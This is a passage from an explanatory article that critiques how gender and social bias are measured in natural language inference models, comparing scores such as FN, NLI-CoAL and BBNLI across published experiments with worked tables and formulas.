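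Because the definition is fixed, the score should also allow comparisons between papers. In practice, the scores of untreated models differ by far more than most debiasing methods change them:

| Experiment | Untreated model | Training corpus | FN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2019 experiments | BERT | SNLI | 0.397 |
| He and colleagues | BERT | SNLI | 0.879 |
| Kaneko and Bollegala | BERT | MNLI | 0.964 |
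| OSCaR, Dev and colleagues | RoBERTa | SNLI | 0.321 |
| OSCaR, Dev and colleagues | RoBERTa | MNLI | 0.002 |

In the OSCaR paper, Dev and colleagues take the near-zero score in the last row as a sign that MNLI contains stronger gender associations than SNLI. But the BERT that Kaneko and Bollegala trained on MNLI labeled 96.4% of the pairs neutral, so the corpus can't be the only cause. The survey *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* doesn't settle which baseline is typical, because all four BERT scores it presents as its own results match the original paper's to three decimals, which is very unlikely for a new training run.

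Training only the output layer also changes the results. With the rest of the model frozen, Context-Debias scored 0.078 instead of 0.906, although the debiased model was the same. He and colleagues compare such results with the projection score of 0.526 from the original experiments. Projection gained 13 points over the original baseline of 0.397, but it seems to have achieved almost nothing when compared with their BERT baseline of 0.512. In their main table, they also include a score of 0.504 for a method called ADELE, copied from a paper that used MNLI. ADELE seems to have made BERT much worse than their baseline of 0.879, but that baseline used SNLI, so we can't tell from these scores whether it did.

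Comparisons are safer within one paper, where the untreated and debiased models share a training corpus and procedure. A rise in FN is informative there if it clearly exceeds the variation between training runs, if accuracy holds for each label, and if the rise is specific to the group the method targets. The nationality and religion tests are an easy way to check the last condition. If removing gender bias raised all three scores by 20 points, a general shift toward neutral would be the obvious explanation, but it would be an unlikely one if only the gender score rose. Kaneko and Bollegala, He and colleagues, and the OSCaR experiments tested only gender.

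## Does counting all three labels by stereotype solve the problem?

Counting all three labels by stereotype solves about half of the problem. Anantaprayoon and colleagues, who criticized FN for treating all wrong labels alike, proposed a replacement called NLI-CoAL ("considering all labels"). For a stereotyped occupation, it counts a wrong label as bias only if it agrees with the stereotype. A model that concludes that nurses are men therefore no longer looks as biased as one that concludes they are women. But a model that answers contradiction to everything still looks very biased, because contradiction is the stereotyped answer for some of the pairs.

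### Which occupations count as stereotyped?

NLI-CoAL needs to know beforehand which way each stereotype runs. Anantaprayoon and colleagues took this from the occupation list that Bolukbasi and colleagues had published, which gives each word two scores between −1 (female) and +1 (male). The gender score shows whether the word has a gender by definition, as "businessman" does. The stereotype score shows which gender people associate with the job. The sorting rule is:

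| Group | Gender score | Stereotype score | English words | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female-typed | between −0.5 and 0.5 | below −0.5 | 13 | nurse, librarian, receptionist |
| Male-typed | between −0.5 and 0.5 | above 0.5 | 87 | surgeon, mechanic, janitor |
| Non-stereotypical | all other words | all other words | 171 | accountant, lawyer, singer |

Bolukbasi and colleagues had ten US crowd-workers judge whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The researchers asked about stereotypes rather than the workers' own views, partly because people may be more comfortable describing their culture's stereotypes.

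Such ratings could simply reflect who does which job. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, compared them with US census figures. The ratings explained 66% of the variation in how closely word vectors linked occupations to women, and the share of women in each job explained 41%. When they put both into one regression, only the ratings remained significant. The ratings therefore seem to capture beliefs beyond employment figures, which is what a stereotype score needs. They add that the raters, US workers on Mechanical Turk, may not represent the US population.

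The sorting rule has a flaw in its last row, because "all other words" includes words with a gender by definition. One of them, "businessman", appears among the published examples of non-stereotypical occupations. "The businessman is playing tennis" entails "The man is playing tennis", but NLI-CoAL counts "entailment" as a biased answer. Dev and colleagues had removed such words from their own list for this reason. The effect on the score is probably small, because each such word adds only about 0.002 for a model that answers its pairs correctly, and ten would add about 0.02.

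For the Japanese and Chinese tests, Anantaprayoon and colleagues translated the English words and kept the American ratings. Some translations changed the meaning. "Caretaker", which is stereotyped as female in the list, became a Chinese word for a guard or jailer, and "pollster" became "opinion poll". The researchers acknowledge that the ratings may not match present-day stereotypes or those of societies that don't speak English.

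### Captions in place of templates

The sentences come from image captions in MSCOCO for English, YJ Captions for Japanese and Flickr8K-CN for Chinese. Anantaprayoon and colleagues chose captions that contained either "man" or "woman" but not both, and replaced that word with a slot, as in "the ___ is skiing alone on the snow". The slot holds an occupation in the premise and a gender word in the hypothesis. Ten captions and two gender words give 20 pairs for each occupation, for a total of 5,420 in English.

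They preferred captions because people wrote them, while template sentences do not reflect how people normally use words. Captions also suit the English models because they resemble the sentences in SNLI, which are captions too. When a classifier trained on SNLI gives a wrong answer, unfamiliar wording is less likely to be the reason than with a template sentence like "The zoologist budgeted for an armchair."

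But a caption can reveal the person's gender even after the word "man" is gone. Anantaprayoon and colleagues say that such sentences are hard to filter out, and give the example of a man with a white beard. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (Sun, Kan and colleagues, 2025) follows the same design and includes an example with a similar problem. The premise describes a nanny who makes a face "as she sits in front of a pizza", and the hypothesis replaces the nanny with a man. Sun and colleagues label the pair neutral because, they say, the premise gives no information about gender. But the word "she" indicates that the nanny is female, so contradiction is at least a defensible answer.

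NLI-CoAL also has only ten captions, each supplying a tenth of the pairs, so a single bad one could noticeably change a model's score. Selvam and colleagues had already found that rewording could move FN by up to 28 points, and nobody has published a similar test of NLI-CoAL's captions.

### The formula

The score uses three numbers, each between 0 and 1:

- e_p is the share of pro-stereotypical pairs (nurse, woman) that the model labels entailment.
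- c_a is the share of anti-stereotypical pairs (nurse, man) that it labels contradiction.
- n_n is the share of non-stereotypical pairs (accountant, man) that it labels neutral.

NLI-CoAL is the average of the first two and the non-neutral share of the third set:

s = (e_p + c_a + (1 − n_n)) / 3

A higher score means more measured bias, and 0 is ideal. For example, the three shares for an English RoBERTa-large are 0.910, 0.430 and 0.456, so s = (0.910 + 0.430 + 0.544) / 3 = 0.628.

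In the earlier split of FN's errors, the non-neutral rate is S + R + U, where S stands for biased inferences, R for reversed-stereotype errors and U for errors on occupations without a clear stereotype. If the three sets are equally large, NLI-CoAL is S + U. It drops R but still counts every non-neutral answer in the non-stereotypical set, whatever the label and whichever gender the hypothesis names, so a third of the new score has the same weakness that Anantaprayoon and colleagues criticized in FN.

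NLI-CoAL also weights the sets differently from FN. Non-stereotypical pairs make up 63% of the English test, so they carry 63% of the weight in FN but only one third in NLI-CoAL. Two models can therefore rank in opposite orders on the two scores even if neither makes any reversed-stereotype errors.

### What did the validation test?

Checking a bias score requires models whose bias is already known. In *Comparing Intrinsic Gender Bias Evaluation Measures without using Human Annotated Examples*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023) made such models by training 11 versions of a language model on text in which the share of sentences about men, as opposed to women, rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A good measure of gender bias should rise with that share. The five measures they tested, all based on word probabilities, had correlations between 0.09 and 0.60.

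Anantaprayoon and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that paper, adapted the method to inference. For each language, they took a BERT model already fine-tuned for NLI and trained it further on 30,000 artificial pairs. Half of these contained non-stereotypical occupations with the correct label, neutral. The other half had wrong labels of two kinds:

- In biased examples, the label followed the stereotype, so (nurse, woman) was entailment and (nurse, man) was contradiction.
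- In what they call non-biased incorrect examples, these two labels changed places.

The bias rate r is the share of biased examples among the wrongly labeled ones. The experiment varied r from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, kept the total number of wrong labels the same, and measured the correlation between the models' scores and r. FN here is the non-neutral rate, so a good score should have a correlation near 1.

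| Model | Non-neutral rate | NLI-CoAL |
|---|---|---|
| English BERT | −0.263 | 0.999 |
| Japanese BERT | none | 1.000 |
| Chinese BERT | −0.535 | 0.997 |

These results look decisive, but they follow almost entirely from the design. Suppose that each BERT learns its artificial labels perfectly. Then a fraction r of the pro-stereotypical pairs get entailment, a fraction r of the anti-stereotypical pairs get contradiction, and all non-stereotypical pairs get neutral. So e_p = r, c_a = r and n_n = 1, which gives

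s = (r + r + 0) / 3 = 2r/3.

This increases linearly with r, so the correlation is exactly 1. The non-neutral rate is 2/3 at every value of r, because each set has 200 pairs and the model gets two of the sets entirely wrong. Since that rate is constant, it has no correlation with r, as in the Japanese result. Anantaprayoon and colleagues similarly explain the negative values in English and Chinese by saying that the score changed so little that slight fluctuations determined the sign.

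The labels should also have been easy to learn, because the training data contained only 30 occupations, ten of each type, and the test used the same 30. The correlations near 1 mainly confirm that BERT can memorize which answers go with which occupation, and that the formula behaves as expected from the algebra.

The published table probably contains a mistake. It marks the English correlation of −0.263 as statistically significant at the 5% level, but not the stronger Chinese correlation of −0.535. With 11 models, a correlation must be at least about 0.60 in magnitude to be significant at that level, so neither is significant.

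The choice of wrong labels matters more. Swapping entailment and contradiction produces a model that systematically goes against the stereotype, like Model B, the invented model that concludes nurses are men. At r = 1 the model resembles Model A, which follows the stereotype. The validation therefore shows that NLI-CoAL can distinguish a stereotype from its reverse, which FN can't do. But the validation includes no model like Model C, which makes the same mistakes for men and women, so it can't show whether the score separates stereotypes from ordinary error.

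Suppose the swapped labels had been random instead, half entailment and half contradiction regardless of the gender word. Then e_p and c_a would both be r + (1 − r)/2, and the score would be (1 + r)/3. The score would still correlate perfectly with r, but the model with r = 0, which has learned no stereotype, would score 0.333, half the 0.667 of the fully stereotyped model. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation, so even a perfect correlation can't show that an unbiased model scores 0.

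The third part of the formula, 1 − n_n, treats all errors as bias, but it went almost untested. Every non-stereotypical pair in the training data was labeled neutral, so 1 − n_n should have stayed near 0 throughout.

Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that with so few sentence patterns and occupations, any evaluation method might get a nearly perfect correlation, and that the setting may not reflect real training data or models. They still consider the setting sufficient to show that their score excludes non-biased errors better than FN does. Their score does do this for reversed-stereotype errors. Kaneko and colleagues had also warned against choosing a bias measure based only on correlations of this kind.

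### Scores for models that ignore gender

We can test the formula by applying it to a few fixed patterns of answers. The values below follow from the definition, though Anantaprayoon and colleagues do not report them. Models A, B and C are the invented models that all had an FN of 0.60.

| Behavior | e_p | c_a | 1 − n_n | NLI-CoAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always entailment | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.667 |
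| Always contradiction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 |
| Random labels | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.444 |
| Model A, follows stereotypes | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Model B, reverses them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model C, same errors for both genders | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.267 |

NLI-CoAL separates the three invented models and gives Model A the highest score, which is an improvement. But Model C still gets two thirds of Model A's score, even though it ignores gender. A program that picks labels at random gets a higher bias score than Model A. A program that always answers contradiction scores as high as the most stereotyped model in the validation would if that model had learned its labels perfectly.

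Model B gets a perfect 0, the same as a model that gets every pair right, even though it draws 120 unsupported conclusions about gender in 300 pairs.

These examples are cases of a general rule. Take a model that makes only group-insensitive errors, meaning that it gives the same wrong label whichever group the hypothesis names, and makes them equally often in all three sets. Let its shares of entailment and contradiction be e and c. Then

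s = (e + c + (e + c)) / 3 = (2/3)(e + c).

Since e + c is the non-neutral rate, such a model scores two thirds of that rate. NLI-CoAL removes one third of these errors and counts the rest as bias.

### Results for 14 existing models

Anantaprayoon and colleagues also scored 14 pretrained models after ordinary fine-tuning, without artificial labels. They used SNLI for English, its Japanese translation JSNLI, and the Chinese corpus OCNLI. The table adds two differences that they don't report, calculated from their published label shares. The first, e_p − e_a, is the entailment share for pro-stereotypical pairs minus the share for anti-stereotypical pairs. The second, c_a − c_p, is the contradiction share for anti-stereotypical pairs minus the share for pro-stereotypical pairs. Stereotyping should make both differences positive, while errors unrelated to gender should leave both near zero.

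| Language and model | Non-neutral rate | NLI-CoAL | e_p − e_a | c_a − c_p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English DistilBERT | 0.738 | 0.725 | 0.779 | 0.557 |
| English BERT-large | 0.618 | 0.649 | 0.622 | 0.715 |
| English RoBERTa-large | 0.601 | 0.628 | 0.857 | 0.426 |
| English BERT-base | 0.596 | 0.621 | 0.779 | 0.484 |
| English RoBERTa-base | 0.413 | 0.464 | 0.449 | 0.563 |
| Japanese Waseda RoBERTa | 0.549 | 0.563 | 0.542 | 0.567 |
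| Japanese Laboro DistilBERT | 0.633 | 0.535 | 0.435 | 0.367 |
| Japanese Tohoku BERT (characters) | 0.515 | 0.503 | 0.513 | 0.396 |
| Japanese Tohoku BERT | 0.346 | 0.360 | 0.311 | 0.388 |
| Japanese Bandai DistilBERT | 0.368 | 0.301 | 0.218 | 0.126 |
| Chinese RoBERTa-large | 0.938 | 0.634 | 0.006 | 0.025 |
| Chinese RoBERTa-base | 0.869 | 0.579 | 0.001 | −0.023 |
| Chinese BERT-base | 0.839 | 0.554 | −0.005 | −0.043 |
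| Chinese BERT (HFL) | 0.508 | 0.336 | −0.003 | −0.056 |

The five English models have the same order under both scores, because they make few reversed-stereotype errors for NLI-CoAL to remove.

Two pairs of Japanese models change places. Laboro DistilBERT has a higher non-neutral rate than Waseda RoBERTa but a lower NLI-CoAL score, because more of its errors go against the stereotype. The new score was meant to make this kind of correction. Bandai DistilBERT and Tohoku BERT change places only because the non-neutral rate does not give equal weight to the three sets. If it did, it would be 0.360 for Bandai and 0.391 for Tohoku, which is already the NLI-CoAL order.

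Anantaprayoon and colleagues use the Japanese scores to draw tentative conclusions about where bias comes from. The Tohoku BERT that splits text into characters scores higher than the one that uses larger units, and Laboro DistilBERT scores higher than Bandai DistilBERT, which they suggest may be due to different pretraining text. In each comparison, both differences in the table are in the same direction, so the conclusions don't depend on the flaw in the score. But each conclusion is based on one pair of models, and the published table doesn't include a range across training runs.

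### The two RoBERTa-large models

The remaining problem is clearest in the English and Chinese versions of RoBERTa-large, which have almost identical NLI-CoAL scores of 0.628 and 0.634, respectively.

| Set and label | English RoBERTa-large | Chinese RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-stereotypical: entailment | 0.910 | 0.008 |
| Pro-stereotypical: contradiction | 0.004 | 0.943 |
| Anti-stereotypical: entailment | 0.053 | 0.002 |
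| Anti-stereotypical: contradiction | 0.430 | 0.968 |
| Non-stereotypical: neutral | 0.456 | 0.075 |

When the hypothesis changes from the stereotyped gender to the other one, the English model's entailment share falls from 91% to 5%, and its contradiction share rises from almost zero to 43%. The Chinese model predicts contradiction more than 90% of the time in every set. The differences in entailment and contradiction shares easily separate the two models, at 0.857 and 0.426 for the English model and 0.006 and 0.025 for the Chinese model.

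All four Chinese models have differences close to zero, and three of them lean very slightly against the stereotype. Their NLI-CoAL scores are also almost exactly what the two-thirds rule predicts for models that ignore gender:

| Model | Two thirds of the non-neutral rate | NLI-CoAL |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese RoBERTa-large | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| Chinese RoBERTa-base | 0.579 | 0.579 |
| Chinese BERT-base | 0.559 | 0.554 |
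| Chinese BERT (HFL) | 0.339 | 0.336 |
| English RoBERTa-large | 0.401 | 0.628 |

So the Chinese scores measure almost only how often these models avoid the neutral label, and this can reverse a ranking. Bandai DistilBERT, a Japanese model, leans toward the stereotype on both labels but scores only 0.301, while the Chinese BERT from HFL scores 0.336 without leaning toward it on either.

Anantaprayoon and colleagues describe the trend in the Chinese models as inconclusive. They suggest that these models learned too little about gender because OCNLI contains fewer gender words than the English and Japanese corpora. They present the ability to detect an inconclusive case as an advantage of their method over FN, which would only indicate extreme bias. But the inconclusive trend shows up in the table of label shares, not in their score. The largest Chinese model still scores higher than four-fifths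 of the Japanese and English models, and they read its score as a sign of "fairly high" bias.

The test found no sign of the stereotypes it measured in the Chinese models, but the near-zero differences don't prove that the models are free of stereotypes. The occupation groups come from American ratings and imperfect translations, so a stereotype specific to China could cancel out within a group. A model that almost always answers "contradiction" can also show only a small difference, even if it is biased.

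### What the differences can still miss

Comparing pro- and anti-stereotypical pairs removes errors that don't depend on gender, but the English word list creates another ambiguity. Of its 100 stereotyped occupations, 87 are male-typed, so the gender word is male in 87% of the pro-stereotypical pairs and female in 87% of the anti-stereotypical pairs.

A model that assumed everyone is a man would answer entailment whenever the hypothesis names a man and contradiction whenever it names a woman, for nurses and surgeons alike. It would have no stereotypes about particular occupations, but e_p and c_a would both be 0.87 and n_n would be 0. Its NLI-CoAL score would therefore be (0.87 + 0.87 + 1) / 3, or about 0.91, which is higher than the score of any of the 14 real models. Both differences would be 0.87 − 0.13 = 0.74, so they wouldn't reveal the cause either.

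A model that treats everyone as a man is biased, but differently from one that associates surgeons with men and nurses with women, and reducing its bias might require different training data. The remedy is to calculate the differences separately for male-typed and female-typed occupations, then average the two results with equal weight. For the model that treats everyone as a man, the two results would be 1 and −1, which average to 0. The published results for the 14 models combine both kinds of occupation, so they don't show how much of the large English differences comes from a general preference for men. With only 13 female-typed occupations, the separate result for that group would also be rather uncertain.

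Sun and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by keeping the gender word male and changing only the kind of occupation. They tested GPT-5.1, a much newer model than the others, on pairs that followed the design of Anantaprayoon and colleagues:

| GPT-5.1, male hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male-typed occupation | 58.9% | 6.3% | 34.8% |
| Female-typed occupation | 36.0% | 6.3% | 57.7% |

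Almost 23% of the answers move from entailment to contradiction when the occupation becomes female-typed, as a stereotype predicts. A general preference for men would not produce this shift, because it would affect both rows equally. The neutral share is the same in both rows, so FN would show no difference.

These figures are hard to interpret because the same table gives an even three-way split as the "label distribution". This may mean a third of the pairs had each right answer, or it could be just a baseline for comparison. GPT-5.1 got nearly 94% of the pairs wrong if every right answer was neutral, but many of its entailments and contradictions were correct if the right answers were evenly split. In either case, the shift between the rows would be evidence of a stereotype as long as both sets had the same mix of right answers, but the total number of biased answers remains unknown.

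In their next benchmark, Sun and colleagues paired the same 87 male-typed occupations with names that fit either gender, such as Alex or Morgan, and hypotheses that begin with "He". The harder version combines the occupation cue with four others that also push models toward entailment: a short hypothesis, heavy word overlap, similar meaning and a speculative word such as "might". Claude Opus 4.7 got 61.1% of these items right without extended reasoning and 63.4% with it. The low accuracy is evidence that the cues mislead models when they occur together, but it doesn't measure gender bias, because a wrong entailment could come from any of the other four cues instead of the occupation.

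## Does comparing predictions for two groups separate bias from error?

Comparing a model's predictions for two groups separates bias from some errors but not from others. A model that always answers contradiction scores as very biased on FN and NLI-CoAL, but a comparison finds no difference because the model gives the same answers for men and women. Random mistakes, however, rarely fall on exactly the same sentences for both groups, so they create differences that a test can wrongly count as bias.

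The comparison needs counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of test items that differ only in the social group they name. BiasNLI already contains such pairs. For example, the premise "The driver owns a cabinet" comes with one hypothesis about a man and another about a woman. FN scores the two items separately, while later tests score them together.

### Male and female hypotheses without a neutral label

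Sharma, Dey and Sinha (2021), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Natural Language Inference*, chose 38 occupations and collected sentences from SNLI and MNLI that mention them. They kept only sentences of at most ten words, with no gender words and no names. When an occupation was rare, they made more sentences by substituting it for other occupations, for example replacing "nurse" with "teacher" in a sentence about a nurse sitting on a park bench. They then used each sentence as the premise for two hypotheses, such as "This text talks about a male occupation" and "This text talks about a female occupation."

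They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and BART (a pretrained model that learned by restoring damaged text) on SNLI and on MNLI, which gave six classifiers. During the test, they discarded the score for neutral and applied softmax to the other two. The probability of entailment then becomes

P = p_E / (p_E + p_C).

Call it P_m for the male hypothesis and P_f for the female one. Sharma and colleagues defined three measures, all in percent:

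- S is the share of premises for which both hypotheses get the same label. A low value indicates bias.
- ΔP is the average size of the difference between P_m and P_f, ignoring its sign. A high value indicates bias.
- B is the share of premises for which the hypothesis that fits the occupation's usual gender has the higher P. A high value indicates bias.

A classifier that ignores the gender word scores 100 on S and 0 on ΔP, even if it always answers contradiction. On B, a classifier with random preferences would score about 50, not 0. The table gives results for premises from each classifier's own training corpus.

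| Training corpus and model | S | ΔP | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, BERT | 51.0 | 43.0 | 70.1 |
| SNLI, RoBERTa | 72.1 | 27.2 | 77.8 |
| SNLI, BART | 61.2 | 34.9 | 74.0 |
| MNLI, BERT | 71.9 | 24.1 | 69.8 |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | 64.4 | 21.9 | 65.1 |
| MNLI, BART | 85.6 | 16.3 | 66.8 |

With premises from two other corpora, B was between 64.5 and 73.8. Sharma and colleagues conclude that all the models are biased and that BERT is the worst, mainly because of its high ΔP, which they consider the most important of the three measures. But B ranks the models differently. Among the SNLI classifiers, RoBERTa has the lowest ΔP and the highest B.

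The measures can disagree because ΔP, like FN, does not show the direction of a bias. A classifier that links nurses with men gets the same ΔP as one that links them equally strongly with women.

An additional experiment by Sharma and colleagues shows this problem. They replaced "This text" in the hypothesis with the whole premise. For the three SNLI classifiers, ΔP was still between 20 and 24, so the gender word still changed the probabilities by more than 20 points on average. But B fell to between 48.8 and 52.5, about what random preferences would give, so the direction of the change no longer depended on the occupation in the way a stereotype predicts. Sharma and colleagues write that a significant bias remains. The classifiers react to gender, but these numbers are not evidence of occupational stereotypes.

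The measures also give conflicting results for debiasing. Adding gender-swapped copies of sentences to SNLI and retraining RoBERTa lowered B from 77.8 to 67.8, which looks like an improvement. But ΔP rose from 27.2 to 34.0 and S fell from 72.1 to 51.5, which both look like more bias.

### What does dropping neutral cost?

One advantage of dropping neutral is that a general shift toward neutral answers, which can raise FN, does not change S, ΔP or B, because the ratio of p_E to p_C stays the same. In the driver example, P is 0.65 for the man and 0.06 for the woman before and after the shift.

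The cost is that the measures no longer show whether the classifier would have answered correctly. Here are invented probabilities for two classifiers and a premise about a mechanic:

| Classifier and hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, male | 0.015 | 0.980 | 0.005 | 0.75 |
| First, female | 0.005 | 0.980 | 0.015 | 0.25 |
| Second, male | 0.750 | 0.000 | 0.250 | 0.75 |
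| Second, female | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.750 | 0.25 |

The first classifier is almost certain of the right answer both times, while the second makes a stereotyped inference both times, yet they get the same S, ΔP and B. The published values of S mean that between 14% and 49% of premises received different labels for the two hypotheses, but only after the right label, neutral, had been removed. Sharma and colleagues do not report how often neutral would have been the most probable label, so we can't work out from their results how often the classifiers they tested would make a biased inference in normal use.

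Neutral is also less clearly the right answer here than in BiasNLI. "This text talks about a female occupation" could be a claim about who usually does the job, and most nurses are women. A model that had learned US employment figures and interpreted the hypothesis this way would get a high B without inferring anything about the nurse on the bench. Sharma and colleagues found that the differences between P_m and P_f followed those employment figures across occupations, which is consistent with both this interpretation and bias.

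### A general preference for "male"

Sharma and colleagues also report B separately for male-dominated and female-dominated occupations. For BERT trained on SNLI, B is 98.2 for the first group and 37.2 for the second. They conclude that the bias is stronger for male-dominated occupations. But a B of 37.2 means that BERT also preferred the "male" hypothesis for about 63% of the premises about female-dominated occupations. The model that treats everyone as a man would have a B of 100 for male-dominated occupations and 0 for female-dominated ones.

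We can calculate the part that does depend on the occupation from their figures. It is the share of premises about male-dominated occupations for which the classifier prefers "male", minus the share of premises about female-dominated occupations for which it prefers "male".

| Training corpus and model | Prefers "male", male-dominated jobs | Prefers "male", female-dominated jobs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
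| SNLI, BERT | 98.2 | 62.8 | 35.4 |
| SNLI, RoBERTa | 83.3 | 28.7 | 54.7 |
| SNLI, BART | 89.1 | 43.7 | 45.5 |
| MNLI, BERT | 95.2 | 59.9 | 35.3 |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | 94.9 | 69.6 | 25.3 |
| MNLI, BART | 90.5 | 60.8 | 29.7 |

All six differences are well above zero, so occupation affects every classifier's predictions. These differences are better evidence of stereotyping than ΔP, because neither random errors nor a general preference for "male" would produce them. They also change the ranking. BERT, supposedly the most biased, has the weakest link between occupation and gender of the three SNLI classifiers, and RoBERTa has the strongest. The differences are probably too small for some jobs and too large for others, because the lists of male and female occupations include some with a fairly even split between men and women, such as designer.

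The overall B is also slightly too high for most of these classifiers. The paper describes 19 occupations of each kind and 1,900 premises, but the published percentages are consistent with 1,050 premises for male-dominated occupations and 900 for female-dominated occupations. If both groups had equal weight, BERT's B on SNLI would be 67.7 instead of 70.1.

Changing the occupation as well as the gender has also been recommended for other bias tests. In *The Missing Minimal Pair*, Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) studied tests that check which of two contrasting sentences a language model assigns a higher probability. They argue that a single pair is often unreliable, because rewriting the same stereotype with another attribute can give a logically inconsistent preference. They propose comparing sentences along two axes, with paraphrases and alternative attributes for each stereotype.

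### BBNLI and its signed score

In *On Measuring Social Biases in Prompt-Based Multi-Task Learning*, Akyürek, Paik and colleagues (2022) considered the earlier tests too artificial. They objected to hypotheses about "a male occupation" and to BiasNLI pairs whose two sentences hardly differ. Their test, BBNLI, takes its premises from news sites, tabloids and religious texts. They wrote the hypotheses by hand to cover 16 stereotypes about gender, race and religion.

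One premise gives the share of men among software engineers at hardware companies, and its hypothesis is "Women are equipped poorly compared to men for software engineering." Swapping the groups produces the anti-stereotypical version. Neutral is the right label for both, because a group's share of the jobs does not show how good its members are at the work.

BBNLI has 3,642 pairs, including some with ordinary hypotheses added as a check. Two doctoral students in psychology independently labeled a fifth of them and agreed almost perfectly (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement). One of them labeled the rest, and the researchers changed or removed pairs whose intended label was in dispute. This gives better reason to believe that neutral is the right answer in BBNLI than in BiasNLI, where a rule assigns the neutral labels.

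Let E_pro and C_pro be the numbers of pro-stereotypical items that a model labels entailment and contradiction, and E_anti and C_anti the same for anti-stereotypical items. E and C are the totals. The BBNLI score is

score = [2 (E_pro + C_anti) / (E + C) − 1] × (1 − accuracy).

The fraction is the share of wrong answers that follow the stereotype. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives a number from −1 (all errors go against the stereotype) to 1 (all errors follow it). The last factor scales this number down when the model makes few errors.

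Baldini and colleagues show that the formula simplifies. Neutral is always right, so 1 − accuracy equals (E + C) / M for a test with M items. Multiplying out gives

score = (E_pro + C_anti) / M − (C_pro + E_anti) / M,

which is the rate of biased inferences minus the rate of reversed-stereotype errors. If the test has as many pro-stereotypical as anti-stereotypical items, the score is also the average of the two differences e_p − e_a and c_a − c_p from the comparison of 14 models. NLI-CoAL could hardly tell the English and Chinese versions of RoBERTa-large apart, but on the stereotyped pairs the BBNLI formula gives 0.64 for the English model and 0.02 for the Chinese one.

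It also separates the three invented models that each have an FN of 0.60. On their 200 pro- and anti-stereotypical pairs, Model A scores 120/200 = 0.6, Model B scores −0.6 and Model C scores 0.

### What did BBNLI find?

Akyürek and colleagues tested T0, a language model trained to do many tasks from written instructions, on the same material presented once as premises and hypotheses and once as questions. T0's average score, multiplied by 100, was 6.79 in NLI form and 19.41 in question form.

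T0 almost never gave the neutral answer, so its FN would have been close to 0, and anyone using FN would have called nearly every answer biased. This would be misleading, because the signed scores imply that many of the answers went against the stereotype. If T0 never answered neutral, a score of 6.79 would mean that about 53% of its answers followed the stereotype and 47% went against it, and a score of 19.41 would mean about 60% and 40%.

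The NLI score may have been low only because T0 answered at random in that form. To check this, Akyürek and colleagues used the ordinary hypotheses, which are paired with the same premises but do not test a stereotype. T0 got about 60% of these right in NLI form, slightly more than as questions, so it was not guessing. But this check mostly covers cases where T0 would give the right answer. When neutral was right, T0 chose between two wrong labels, and that choice could still have been fairly arbitrary.

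The form of the question also changed which stereotypes looked strongest:

| Stereotype | NLI form | As questions |
|---|---|---|
| Women are homemakers | 19.87 | 10.77 |
| Men are surgeons | −0.34 | 21.55 |
| Black people are poor | 18.79 | 56.97 |
| Muslim men have many wives | 11.90 | 43.65 |
| Muslim women are invisible | 0.00 | 14.14 |

A reader who saw only the NLI column would conclude that T0 had no stereotype about surgeons, but the other column suggests a fairly strong one. Akyürek and colleagues think the difference comes from T0's training, which included no NLI data but dozens of question-answering datasets that probably contained stereotypes. Whatever the reason, a model that scores near zero on one form of a test may not score near zero on another.

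*DecodingTrust* (2023), an early evaluation of OpenAI's chat models, used BBNLI on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These models are long out of date, but the results show how easily one can misread the score. On the original scale from −1 to 1, the averages were:

| Model | NLI form | As questions |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | 0.068 | 0.194 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.048 | 0.042 |
| GPT-4 | 0.071 | 0.107 |

*DecodingTrust* concludes from these low scores that both GPT models resist bias in either direction. Yet GPT-4's score in NLI form is slightly higher than that of T0, which hardly ever answered correctly. A score near zero can mean that a model usually answers neutral, or that it makes many errors that happen to balance. The published BBNLI results for the GPT models don't include accuracy, so we can't tell which explains their scores, including GPT-4's average of −0.01 for gender in NLI form.

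### Errors that cancel out

By the time Baldini and colleagues took up BBNLI, it had become too easy for models fine-tuned on NLI data. Four such classifiers answered between 91.8% and 97.4% of its stereotype items correctly. But small changes of wording often led the same classifiers to make mistakes, so Baldini and colleagues built a harder version, BBNLI-next, in four steps:

1. They removed words from the hypotheses and had BERT suggest 20 replacements for each gap.
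2. They tried the new items on three of the classifiers (ELECTRA, RoBERTa and BART) and kept an item only if at least one got it wrong.
3. They read the remaining hypotheses, more than 5,000 of them, and removed those that made no sense or expressed no stereotype. One of the rejected sentences was "When it comes to child care men should take the hit and run."
4. They added the version with the other group for every item that lacked one.

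The resulting test has 12,860 items, and the average accuracy of the four classifiers fell from about 95% to 57.5%. This is partly because the researchers selected items that classifiers got wrong. ELECTRA got 9,322 of the candidate items wrong, compared with 4,751 for BART and 3,720 for RoBERTa. Its mistakes therefore had the most influence on the test, and its accuracy of 33.8% is not very surprising. ALBERT's result is more informative because the researchers didn't use ALBERT to select items. Its accuracy still fell from 95.7% to 68.9%, so many of the items are hard for other models too.

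The harder test exposed a weakness in the BBNLI score. The table gives percentages of all items:

| Classifier and test | Biased inferences | Reversed-stereotype errors | BBNLI score × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, BBNLI | 1.88 | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| BART, BBNLI-next | 20.27 | 19.49 | 0.78 |
| RoBERTa, BBNLI | 1.31 | 1.27 | 0.04 |
| RoBERTa, BBNLI-next | 16.78 | 15.95 | 0.83 |

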